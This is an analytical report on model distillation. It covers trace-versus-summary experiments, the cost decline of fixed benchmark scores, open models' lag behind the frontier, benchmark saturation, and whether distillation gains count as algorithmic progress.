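The results give both sides of the dispute some support. Reinforcement learning added 12 to 29 points, more than the exact traces added at either stage. The student that had seen only summaries scored higher after reinforcement learning than the student given exact traces had scored before it. Lambert and Millidge would predict this, even though OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning.

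But the lead from exact traces persisted afterwards. It shrank from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro and grew from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. A longer run might have closed the gap or widened it.

These scores are for the largest budget, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count. When OpenAI cut the budget to about 16,000, the order on ExploitBench reversed, and the student trained on summaries led 18.0 to 13.6. The other student had probably learned to reason at greater length than the smaller budget allowed.

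The experiment compares two kinds of teacher output, so it can't show how well the student would have done without a teacher. It also covers only one student model and one training recipe, though OpenAI plans to test others. It is still the best published evidence that access to a frontier model's hidden reasoning makes a difference in a domain where American models lead.

### The follower's ceiling

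Epoch AI approaches the question by looking at developers' resources. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with so much less compute can try to find better methods than the leaders, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs, but only finding better methods could put it ahead.

Epoch doubts that small developers innovate faster, because testing ideas at scale takes a lot of compute. When they do find an improvement, the leaders can use it too. DeepSeek, for example, published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1. Distillation, by contrast, helps the follower much more than the leader, so Epoch considers it the most convincing explanation of how developers with little compute keep up.

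Epoch's estimate of the benefit from distillation is rough. R1's distilled students matched the GPQA scores of ordinary models pretrained with several times as much compute, and on MATH the saving was several orders of magnitude. Epoch distrusts estimates that vary this much, so it looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though other improvements also contributed. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but does not make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage.

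In terms of compute-equivalent gain, a leader with $R$ times the follower's compute keeps an effective advantage of

$$\frac{R}{g}$$

where $g$ is the follower's gain from distillation. If $R$ is 10 and $g$ is 4, the leader still has the equivalent of 2.5 times as much compute. A larger $g$ would close the gap, but $g$ is unlikely to stay large as it closes, because a student that has almost caught up with its teacher has little left to learn from it.

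Reinforcement learning can take the student past that teacher, as it did for Skywork, but the leader trains its next model in the meantime. Epoch notes that even a follower who understood every new method on release day would need perhaps three months for a training run. Leaders can also withhold their best models from the public. Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

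Even those most worried about distillation tend to describe China as a follower. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that distillation helps China "remain an even faster follower". Epoch does allow that distillation could indirectly help a developer take the lead, since one that has caught up cheaply needs a smaller breakthrough of its own to get ahead.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

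A matched set of training runs would answer most of the question. A developer would give three copies of one base model the same problems and the same reinforcement learning recipe. One copy would start with traces from a closed American model, another with traces from an open Chinese model, and the third with none. The developer would then measure how much compute each copy needed to reach the same score. If the copy without traces needed 20% more, Millidge would be right that losing access would do little harm. If it needed five times as much, the US officials' view would look much stronger. If the other two copies needed similar amounts, Chinese developers could replace their American teachers with Chinese ones. The tests would have to include agentic work and a new domain such as CritPt, because traces are easiest to do without in contest mathematics.

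Developers' efforts to protect their models may provide cruder evidence sooner. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early signs that new measures had cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. If Chinese models depend heavily on that data, those trained from late 2026 should fall further behind American ones.

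A wider gap would be hard to interpret, though, because Washington announced tighter limits on chip sales to China in November, and a chip shortage would also widen the gap. An unchanged gap would be more informative. Developers could rely for a while on text they had already collected, but it would become less useful as American models improved.

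## How fast cheap models reach past frontier scores

Abilities that once required the most expensive models soon become much cheaper, whichever country the teacher model comes from. In late 2026, OpenAI cut the cost of matching one of its own best models by roughly 85% in about eleven weeks. But the best models improved over the same weeks, and most cheap models are still far behind them on the hardest tests.

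### The cost of a fixed score

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score over time on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. In January 2025 an OpenAI model reached it for about 30 cents a question. (The paper calls the model o3, but the date is that of the smaller o3-mini.) Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents a question.

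The cost fell much faster in this example than it does on average. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, 30 cents would have fallen to about 0.6 cents in 18 months, which is still 16 times what Luna cost. Costs fall fastest when a score is new, by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up.

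The rate of decline also varied by subject, with costs falling 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs barely changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

Other estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The cost of an answer depends on the price per token and the number of tokens. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but uses four times as many tokens, the cost of an answer falls only 2.5-fold. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that token prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites a study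 in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024.

### GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its best model, in early September 2026, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that Sol matched Astra's score of 57 on the index, a weighted average of nine tests, at about 15% of the cost per task (about $0.94, compared with $6.24).

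At Epoch's average rate, the cost of matching Astra's score would have fallen by only about 40% in that time. Astra's high launch price helps explain the difference. Artificial Analysis reported in September that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits Roodman and Bye's idea that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance.

Sol did not match Astra on Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents. The previous version, GPT-6.1 Sol, was 2 points behind Astra in September. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it more often left out key facts on one of the tests.

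The absolute frontier advanced at the same time. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released alongside Sol, scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher. But Sol was the bigger change for someone with a fixed budget. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also costs about a dollar a task at its lowest effort setting, where it scores 35. It scores 59 at its highest setting, but in October that setting cost about $10 a task.

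### How many months behind

One can also measure catching up in time. The usual method is to take the best score a group of models has reached and count the days between when the frontier first reached that score and when the group did.

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. The result held on GPQA, MMLU, the Intelligence Index and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. There does not seem to be a newer estimate for consumer cards. The card's memory limits the size of the model. A 32-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, which a high-end gaming card can hold.

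Newer figures cover open models of any size, most of which need far more than one card. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag can be longer in a single field. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model in cybersecurity and was 6 to 7 months behind.

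It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and found that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026. But across 18 separate measures, Dborin found that the average lag had stayed just under five months. Raschka's chart, dated 3 December, still shows a lag of 93 days, which suggests that Dborin was right to doubt the first trend line.

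### How much of the fall comes from distillation

Distillation should contribute to falling costs, because each new frontier model can be a better teacher for the next small one. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks distillation is the main reason that running a model of a given quality takes less and less compute. This drop in compute is only part of the fall in price. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models to limit the effect of competition, then divided out the falling price of hardware. That left an improvement of about 3-fold a year, most of which Byrnes attributes to distillation.

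These causes multiply, so a 13-fold fall could combine this 3-fold improvement with a 4.3-fold fall from everything else. If distillation accounts for more than half of the 3-fold improvement on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a 1.7-fold to 3-fold improvement a year. That would be 21% to 43% of Epoch's decline on the same scale. The calculation is rough because it combines studies that used different tests and periods. Byrnes also writes that he has no experience training language models and wrote the post quickly.

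He argues partly by elimination. Better serving software can make a chip produce more text, for example by storing each parameter in fewer bits, but a parameter needs at least one bit and a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time. Sparse architectures, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token, made training perhaps two or three times as efficient. Such improvements run out, whereas distillation can keep lowering costs as long as the teachers keep improving. This is persuasive about the long run, but over the few years for which there is data, several successive one-off improvements could look much like a steady trend. Small models also improve through reinforcement learning, as Skywork's did after DeepSeek had distilled it.

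Hardware may contribute more than it usually gets credit for. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity of AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which affect how fast a model generates text. Anyone who adjusts only for arithmetic speed would miss this extra 1.8-fold gain and could mistakenly attribute it to distillation.

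Companies also change their prices. OpenAI charged half as much per token for GPT-6 Sol as for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cost per task fell by nearly the same proportion, from $1.99 to $1.05. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reported a cost of $0.72 per task for the replacement, even though it wrote 10% to 30% more. The listed prices were the same, except that OpenAI halved the charge for reusing input the model had already processed. Outsiders cannot tell whether such cuts come from a smaller model, cheaper serving or a thinner profit margin. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the overall fall came from AI companies selling at a loss.

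Labs could settle much of this by describing how they train their cheaper models, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, but they rarely do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* covers professional work, coding, security and pricing, but not how OpenAI trained Sol. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI distilled its earlier "mini" models from larger ones and that they probably had several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but Epoch adds that the mini models often do worse on tasks that require extensive factual knowledge.

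### Tests that no longer separate the models

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to 100% that their scores no longer show how far ahead of other models they are. Suppose the stronger of two models always has three times the weaker one's odds of answering correctly, so the gap in ability is the same on every test. On a hard test where the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores 75%. On an easy test where the weaker model scores 98%, the stronger one scores 99.3%, a difference of less than half a problem on a contest of 30.

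Saturation also makes lags look shorter. A cheap model only has to match the leader's score, even if the leader could have solved much harder problems than the test contained. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set shouldn't be used to judge the gap over several years.

Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 because the test was saturated. In October, it replaced several more tests with harder ones, and the gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12.

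Difficulty may not be the only reason the gap widened. The new index also relies more on private tests, and 60% of it now uses questions or answers that developers cannot see. Epoch warns that distilled models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. If such tuning had raised open models' scores on public tests, switching to private tests of the same difficulty would still have widened the gap.

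The table gives some of the October results, which predate GPT-6.2. CritPt v2 has 40 research-level physics questions here, after the removal of 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks for agents working at a command line. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether the maintainer of a real software project would accept the model's change.

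| Model | Cost per index task | Index | CritPt v2 | Terminal-Bench-Science | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10.04 | 58 | 61 | 59 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $6.24 | 57 | 72 | 63 | 42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $1.27 | 55 | 69 | 58 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 46 | 45 | 34 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 36 | – | 20 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 32 | – | 13 | 28 |

Cheaper models vary widely in how close they come to Astra on hard tests. GPT-6.1 Sol scored within 5 points of Astra on both science tests at a fifth of the cost. But Haiku, Anthropic's small model, solved only a third as many of the scientific tasks as Astra, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved a fifth as many. Most of the open models scored below 10% on those tasks. However, Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the nine tests.

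Even the weakest model in the table is probably much larger than VibeThinker-3B, since the original V4-Flash had 284 billion parameters. Epoch's analyst would be "pretty surprised" if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities, and the results for Haiku and Flash give little reason to disagree.

The best models have made progress on mathematical problems that nobody had solved, according to CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, published in August 2026. Matching an older frontier model's index score at 15% of the cost is useful, but it is not evidence that a cheap model could make similar progress on unsolved problems.

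The leading models can still improve a lot on more ordinary work. In November, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### How lower costs could produce new results

Cheaper models cannot move the absolute frontier, because its definition ignores cost. But everyone has a limited budget, so the best result anyone actually obtains depends partly on how much that budget can buy.

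Suppose a laboratory has $1,000 to spend on one very hard problem, and a computer can check the answers. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with a small probability $p$, a budget of $B$ pays for $B/c$ attempts, so the chance of solving the problem is pass@k with $k = B/c$:

$$1-(1-p)^{B/c}\approx 1-e^{-Bp/c}$$

What matters is therefore $p/c$, the expected number of successes per dollar. The table uses the index's average costs per task for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with invented success rates:

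| Model | Attempts for $1,000 | Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 160 | 0.1% | 15% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, equally able | 1,068 | 0.1% | 66% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, a third as able | 1,068 | 0.033% | 30% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, a tenth as able | 1,068 | 0.01% | 10% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, unable | 1,068 | 0% | 0% |

Sol is the better choice if its success rate is more than 15% of Astra's. Similar average scores on the index do not guarantee this, because the models may differ much more on the hardest problems. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and a model that makes the same mistake on a problem every time gains little from repeated attempts.

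Models can't solve some problems however many attempts a budget allows. Epoch AI agrees that when a model can solve a task by using more computation, doing so is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning. But it adds that reinforcement learning has made tasks possible that no amount of extra computation could have solved before, including many of the long tasks used by the evaluator METR. Low costs can still help with such tasks indirectly, because cheaper attempts let the same budget pay for more reinforcement learning.

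Cheap models also make it possible to divide work among many agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon run if they used cheap models. CatalystNeuro points out that much useful work, such as reading every scientific paper on a topic, only needs a good-enough model applied thousands of times. A stronger model could then focus on the few papers that matter.

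Research on AI itself may benefit most. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and cheaper agents can write the code for more of them and analyse the results. It considers the resulting speed-up noticeable so far and expects it to grow. But cheaper agents do not make the experiments themselves cheaper to run, so a shortage of chips eventually limits this route too.

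Checking the results can also become the main expense. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article noted that the cost of finished work includes retries, verification and the person who approves it, and expected that total to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. In the example above, a thousand answers from Sol would cost $1,000, but having an expert spend ten minutes checking each one, at $100 an hour, would cost nearly $17,000. Cheap attempts are therefore most likely to produce new results in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check them.

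## Whether distillation gains count as algorithmic progress

AI forecasters usually combine growth in the compute developers use with algorithmic progress, which lowers the compute needed for a given level of ability. Whether distillation gains count as algorithmic progress depends on what one wants to forecast and on whether one includes the compute used to train the teacher. Considered alone, a small student seems to show algorithmic progress, because it can reach a score that took far more compute a year earlier.

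### What the definitions include

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress to include compute savings from better data as well as from better algorithms, so distillation qualifies. The essay's example is DistilBERT, a student of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

The same example supports the opposite answer. Producing DistilBERT took 103% of BERT's compute when BERT's own training is included, so distillation saved no training compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that researchers usually count only the small model's compute, and that this understated figure appears as a large efficiency gain. A true improvement in training would also let a developer get more out of its largest run. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, distillation reproduces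 the existing level of ability with fewer resources, but it does not help a 10²⁵-operation run exceed that level.

Gundlach and colleagues measure only the efficiency of pretraining, so their estimate excludes distillation done afterward. In *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, they attribute most of the past decade's efficiency gains to a few innovations that help more as compute grows.

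Byrnes takes a middle position in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which sorts the improvements into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | Sparse architectures, better optimisers | Probably under 10-fold since 2018, apart from the Transformer design itself |
| Longer inputs | Attention methods that need less memory | Important, but not quantified |
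| Optimisations for particular hardware | Faster code, fewer bits per number | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, filtering, distillation | Large, but not quantified for training |
| Changes that are not about efficiency | Reasoning, human feedback, tools, images | Not applicable |

Distillation is in the data category, and reasoning is in the last one. A student of R1 benefits from both, so its score alone can't show how much each contributed. Byrnes also separates training efficiency from efficiency in use, and thinks distillation matters most for efficiency in use.

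### Data progress

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that data deserves most of the credit. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs much better. Millidge attributes this to Qwen3's data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks on which people test models. Llama 2 probably knows more about things nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

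Millidge wrote from experience and admitted that the post offered no detailed evidence. He proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data, with compute held fixed. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, reports such an experiment. The researchers chose one public training recipe and one public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of them. Over that period, better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

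The experiment supports Millidge, with two large reservations. Its biggest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than training a frontier model takes, and the researchers suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. They also tested no synthetic data, so the experiment provides a lot of evidence about selecting web pages but none about distillation.

Whether distillation counts as "data" or "algorithms" is partly a matter of labels, because rejection sampling and on-policy distillation are algorithms for producing better training data. For a forecast, it matters more whether the improvement requires a stronger model to exist already.

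### Dividing the teacher's cost

A simple formula shows how much the accounting matters. If $n$ students share a teacher, the cost per student is

$$c(n) = S + G + \frac{T}{n}$$

where $S$ is the cost of training the student, $G$ the cost of generating its traces and $T$ the cost of the teacher. Xu and colleagues put VibeThinker-1.5B's post-training at $7,800 and R1's at $294,000, both at $2 per chip-hour. They did not name VibeThinker's teacher, so treating R1 as the teacher is an assumption. $G$ is zero here because most of VibeThinker's data was public, and R1's $294,000 already includes about $10,000 for generating DeepSeek's fine-tuning data.

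| Costs included | 1 student | 100 students | 10,000 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's post-training | $7,800 | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Plus R1's post-training | $301,800 | $10,740 | $7,829 |
| Plus DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3 | $5.9 million | $66,500 | $8,387 |

In the first row, VibeThinker cost 38 times less than R1. With R1's post-training included, the total for one student is 3% more than the cost of R1 alone. The cost per student falls to about half of R1's with two students, and to one twenty-seventh with a hundred.

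The last row uses V3's reported cost as a stand-in for the cost of pretraining R1's base model. It still leaves out the pretraining of VibeThinker's own base model, which Alibaba paid for. Including it would raise every figure in the table by the same amount, and would matter most where the teacher's share is small.

None of these figures includes failed experiments. If experiments doubled the post-training costs of both models, the figures in the second row would double and the comparison with R1 would stay the same. But R1 was a much more novel kind of model than VibeThinker and probably needed more trial and error. If its post-training cost ten times the reported sum, the cost per student would be about $2.9 million with one student and about $37,200 with a hundred.

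Dividing $T$ by $n$ makes sense when estimating what a typical student costs society. A company that downloads R1's traces for free can reasonably ignore $T$. But the first time anyone reaches a new level of ability, the developer has to pay the teacher's full cost before there are any students to spread it across. R1 also had users of its own, so assigning its whole cost to students overstates what they cost if DeepSeek would have built it anyway.

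### What the compute comparison in *Scale or Reason?* leaves out

The same problem affects careful academic comparisons, such as the September 2025 paper in which Boizard and colleagues compared one teacher's reasoning traces with its ordinary answers as training data. These are the students' scores on open-ended mathematics after training on the main set of 1.3 million questions on general subjects:

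| Student's parameters | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 17.7 | 24.1 | 39.9 | 45.0 | 53.6 |
| Reasoning traces | 22.4 | 43.7 | 55.4 | 66.3 | 74.7 |

Students trained on reasoning traces score higher than students of the same size trained on ordinary answers, but this advantage doesn't hold at equal compute. Training the 1.5B student on traces took 1.6 times as much compute as training the 7B student on ordinary answers, and the 1.5B student scored slightly lower. On general multiple-choice questions, a 3B student trained on traces needed 5 times as much compute as a 7B student trained on ordinary answers to reach similar accuracy.

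The paper is not entirely consistent about when training on traces becomes worthwhile. In one part, ordinary answers do better at every level of training compute, though the gap narrows as students grow. In a later part, traces do better on open-ended tasks from 7 billion parameters upward. The safest reading is that the choice becomes close at about that size, and that below it, training a larger student on ordinary answers is the better option.

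Boizard and colleagues counted the student's compute but not the teacher's. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes 2 operations for every parameter in use, and training on it takes 6. Their teacher, a Qwen3 model, uses 22 billion parameters per token, so generating one takes about 44 billion operations. Training on that token takes 42 billion operations for the 7B student but only 9 billion for the 1.5B student, so most of the compute for the smaller student goes to generating its training text.

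Including the compute the teacher used to write the answers would widen the 1.6-fold saving on open-ended mathematics to about 4.6-fold if each set of answers served one student, or about 2.6-fold if five students shared it, as in the experiment. Omitting it understated the compute that traces required, even before counting the teacher's training.

### How much compute reasoning training was worth

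Distillation from a reasoning model passes on an earlier invention, so it helps to know what the invention itself was worth. In 2025, Ho and Berg estimated this for Epoch AI as a compute-equivalent gain. They fitted a curve $f$ that relates pretraining compute to test scores in OpenAI's GPT series, and used it to ask how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(\text{score of o1})}{\text{compute of GPT-4o}}$$

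Ho and Berg estimated that reasoning improved GPQA Diamond scores as much as multiplying training compute by about 9 would have. Other tests and models gave multiples of similar size, with a central estimate of about 10, though those for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100. Ho and Berg thought the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from, so reasoning was a very large algorithmic improvement, at least on mathematics and science tests. About a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no benefit.

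They called several parts of their own method suspicious. Reasoning models do better partly because they write more. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking on, and by their rough calculation the extra thinking contributed about as much as the training. They also had to guess which models formed a pair, assuming, for example, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. Other improvements in pretraining could also have distorted the curve, in which case the true gain might be larger.

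Ho and Berg had too little data to do the same for DeepSeek, and distillation would have complicated the result. V3 had already learned from an earlier R1 model, so comparing V3 with R1 would understate the gains from reasoning training.

### Two errors in forecasts

A small group can hope to match the next frontier model's contest scores cheaply, but only after another developer has built that model or something close to it. The falling cost of matching an old score therefore reflects followers' costs better than the cost of reaching a new frontier. A $7,800 student model that outscores R1 at mathematics doesn't show that the next advance will also cost thousands of dollars.

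Double-counting is harder to notice. Forecasters often multiply a developer's compute by its efficiency gains to get "effective compute". Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute one year and uses all of it on its best model. The next year it has 400, and uses 380 on a new teacher and 20 on a student that nearly matches the teacher. The distillation gain is 380 ÷ 20, or 19. Multiplying this by the fourfold growth in compute gives a 76-fold increase in effective compute. But the teacher, which is the developer's best model, used only 3.8 times as much compute as last year's best model, and the student is no better than the teacher. The calculation counts the teacher's compute twice, once in the growth in compute and again in the student's gain.

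Yearly rates can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a student always costs a tenth as much as its teacher. If better training methods halve the teacher's cost every year, the student's cost halves too. A forecaster who multiplies the trend for large models by the trend for distilled ones counts the same improvement twice. Distillation adds to the rate only if distillation methods also improve.

The same risk applies to the gain from reasoning. If reasoning training gives a tenfold gain, and distilling a reasoning model into a student appears to give another tenfold gain, part of the second gain comes from the teacher's reasoning training.

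Byrnes suspects a different kind of double-counting behind an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic progress was about 4-fold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, they might call this a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who had assumed the share stayed constant would already have counted it as growth in compute.

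Separate gains may not multiply, even when each is real. In the experiment with old and new data, multiplying the 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains gives 44-fold, but the measured gain from both changes together was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

Such errors make already uncertain estimates less reliable. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10-fold software progress a year, with a range of 2- to 50-fold. Some of the studies it reviews tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, which suggests that distillation does not explain all of it.

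### Anthropic's smaller training runs

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. These statements give new reason to think that methods matter more than outsiders had assumed.

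Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, gave the same limit on X and added that many of the models had used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026) reports that he credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. The limit covers both pretraining and post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion.

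These claims do not separate distillation from other algorithmic progress. 机器之心 describes the limit as applying to a single training run, so if a Claude model had learned from a larger one, the figure would exclude the larger model's training. In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.8 might have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5, but offered no direct evidence. Nesov also pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations.

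Kaplan also published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, which measures how well its models predict text before reinforcement learning. That curve can't settle the question either. It wouldn't reflect any distillation in post-training. If a model had learned from a teacher's probabilities during pretraining, as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did, the loss might fall, but the curve wouldn't show that distillation was the cause.

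The runs are strong evidence of algorithmic progress in the ordinary sense if they had no larger teachers. If they did, part of the apparent saving in compute came from compute already used on the teachers. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing, for each model, the compute of every other model that supplied its training data or rewards.

### Would the gain survive without a stronger model?

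Whether a gain would remain if no stronger model existed is a better test of algorithmic progress than the name of the technique. A developer could run this test by training two models from the same base model, with the same total compute budget and no outside traces. The first would use the whole budget for its own training, while the second would share it with a teacher that the developer also had to train, so that $S + G + T$ equaled the same total. If the distilled model did better, distillation would have raised performance at equal compute, which is algorithmic progress on any definition.

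Nobody seems to have run this test at the frontier, but earlier results suggest how it might turn out. Thinking Machines' quick transfer between two copies of an 8B model would fail it, because the teacher's training counts towards the budget. Merging specialists has a better chance of passing, since it slightly outperformed mixed reinforcement learning in the comparison by Xiaomi and Peking University, although that comparison did not hold total compute equal.

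Reasoning training clearly counts as algorithmic progress, because R1-Zero learned to reason without a teacher's traces. Most of VibeThinker's 38-fold saving over R1 probably does not count, although its reinforcement learning might still help a model that had reached the same starting point another way.

The test is too strict for improvements in distillation itself. On-policy distillation can't work without a teacher, yet it reached the same score with several times less compute than further training on traces. A fair comparison gives both methods the same teacher. The saving is real progress in transferring ability, and a forecast of how quickly followers catch up should include it. A forecast of the best model anyone can build should include it only to the extent that the leaders use distillation to build that model, with the teachers' compute counted once.
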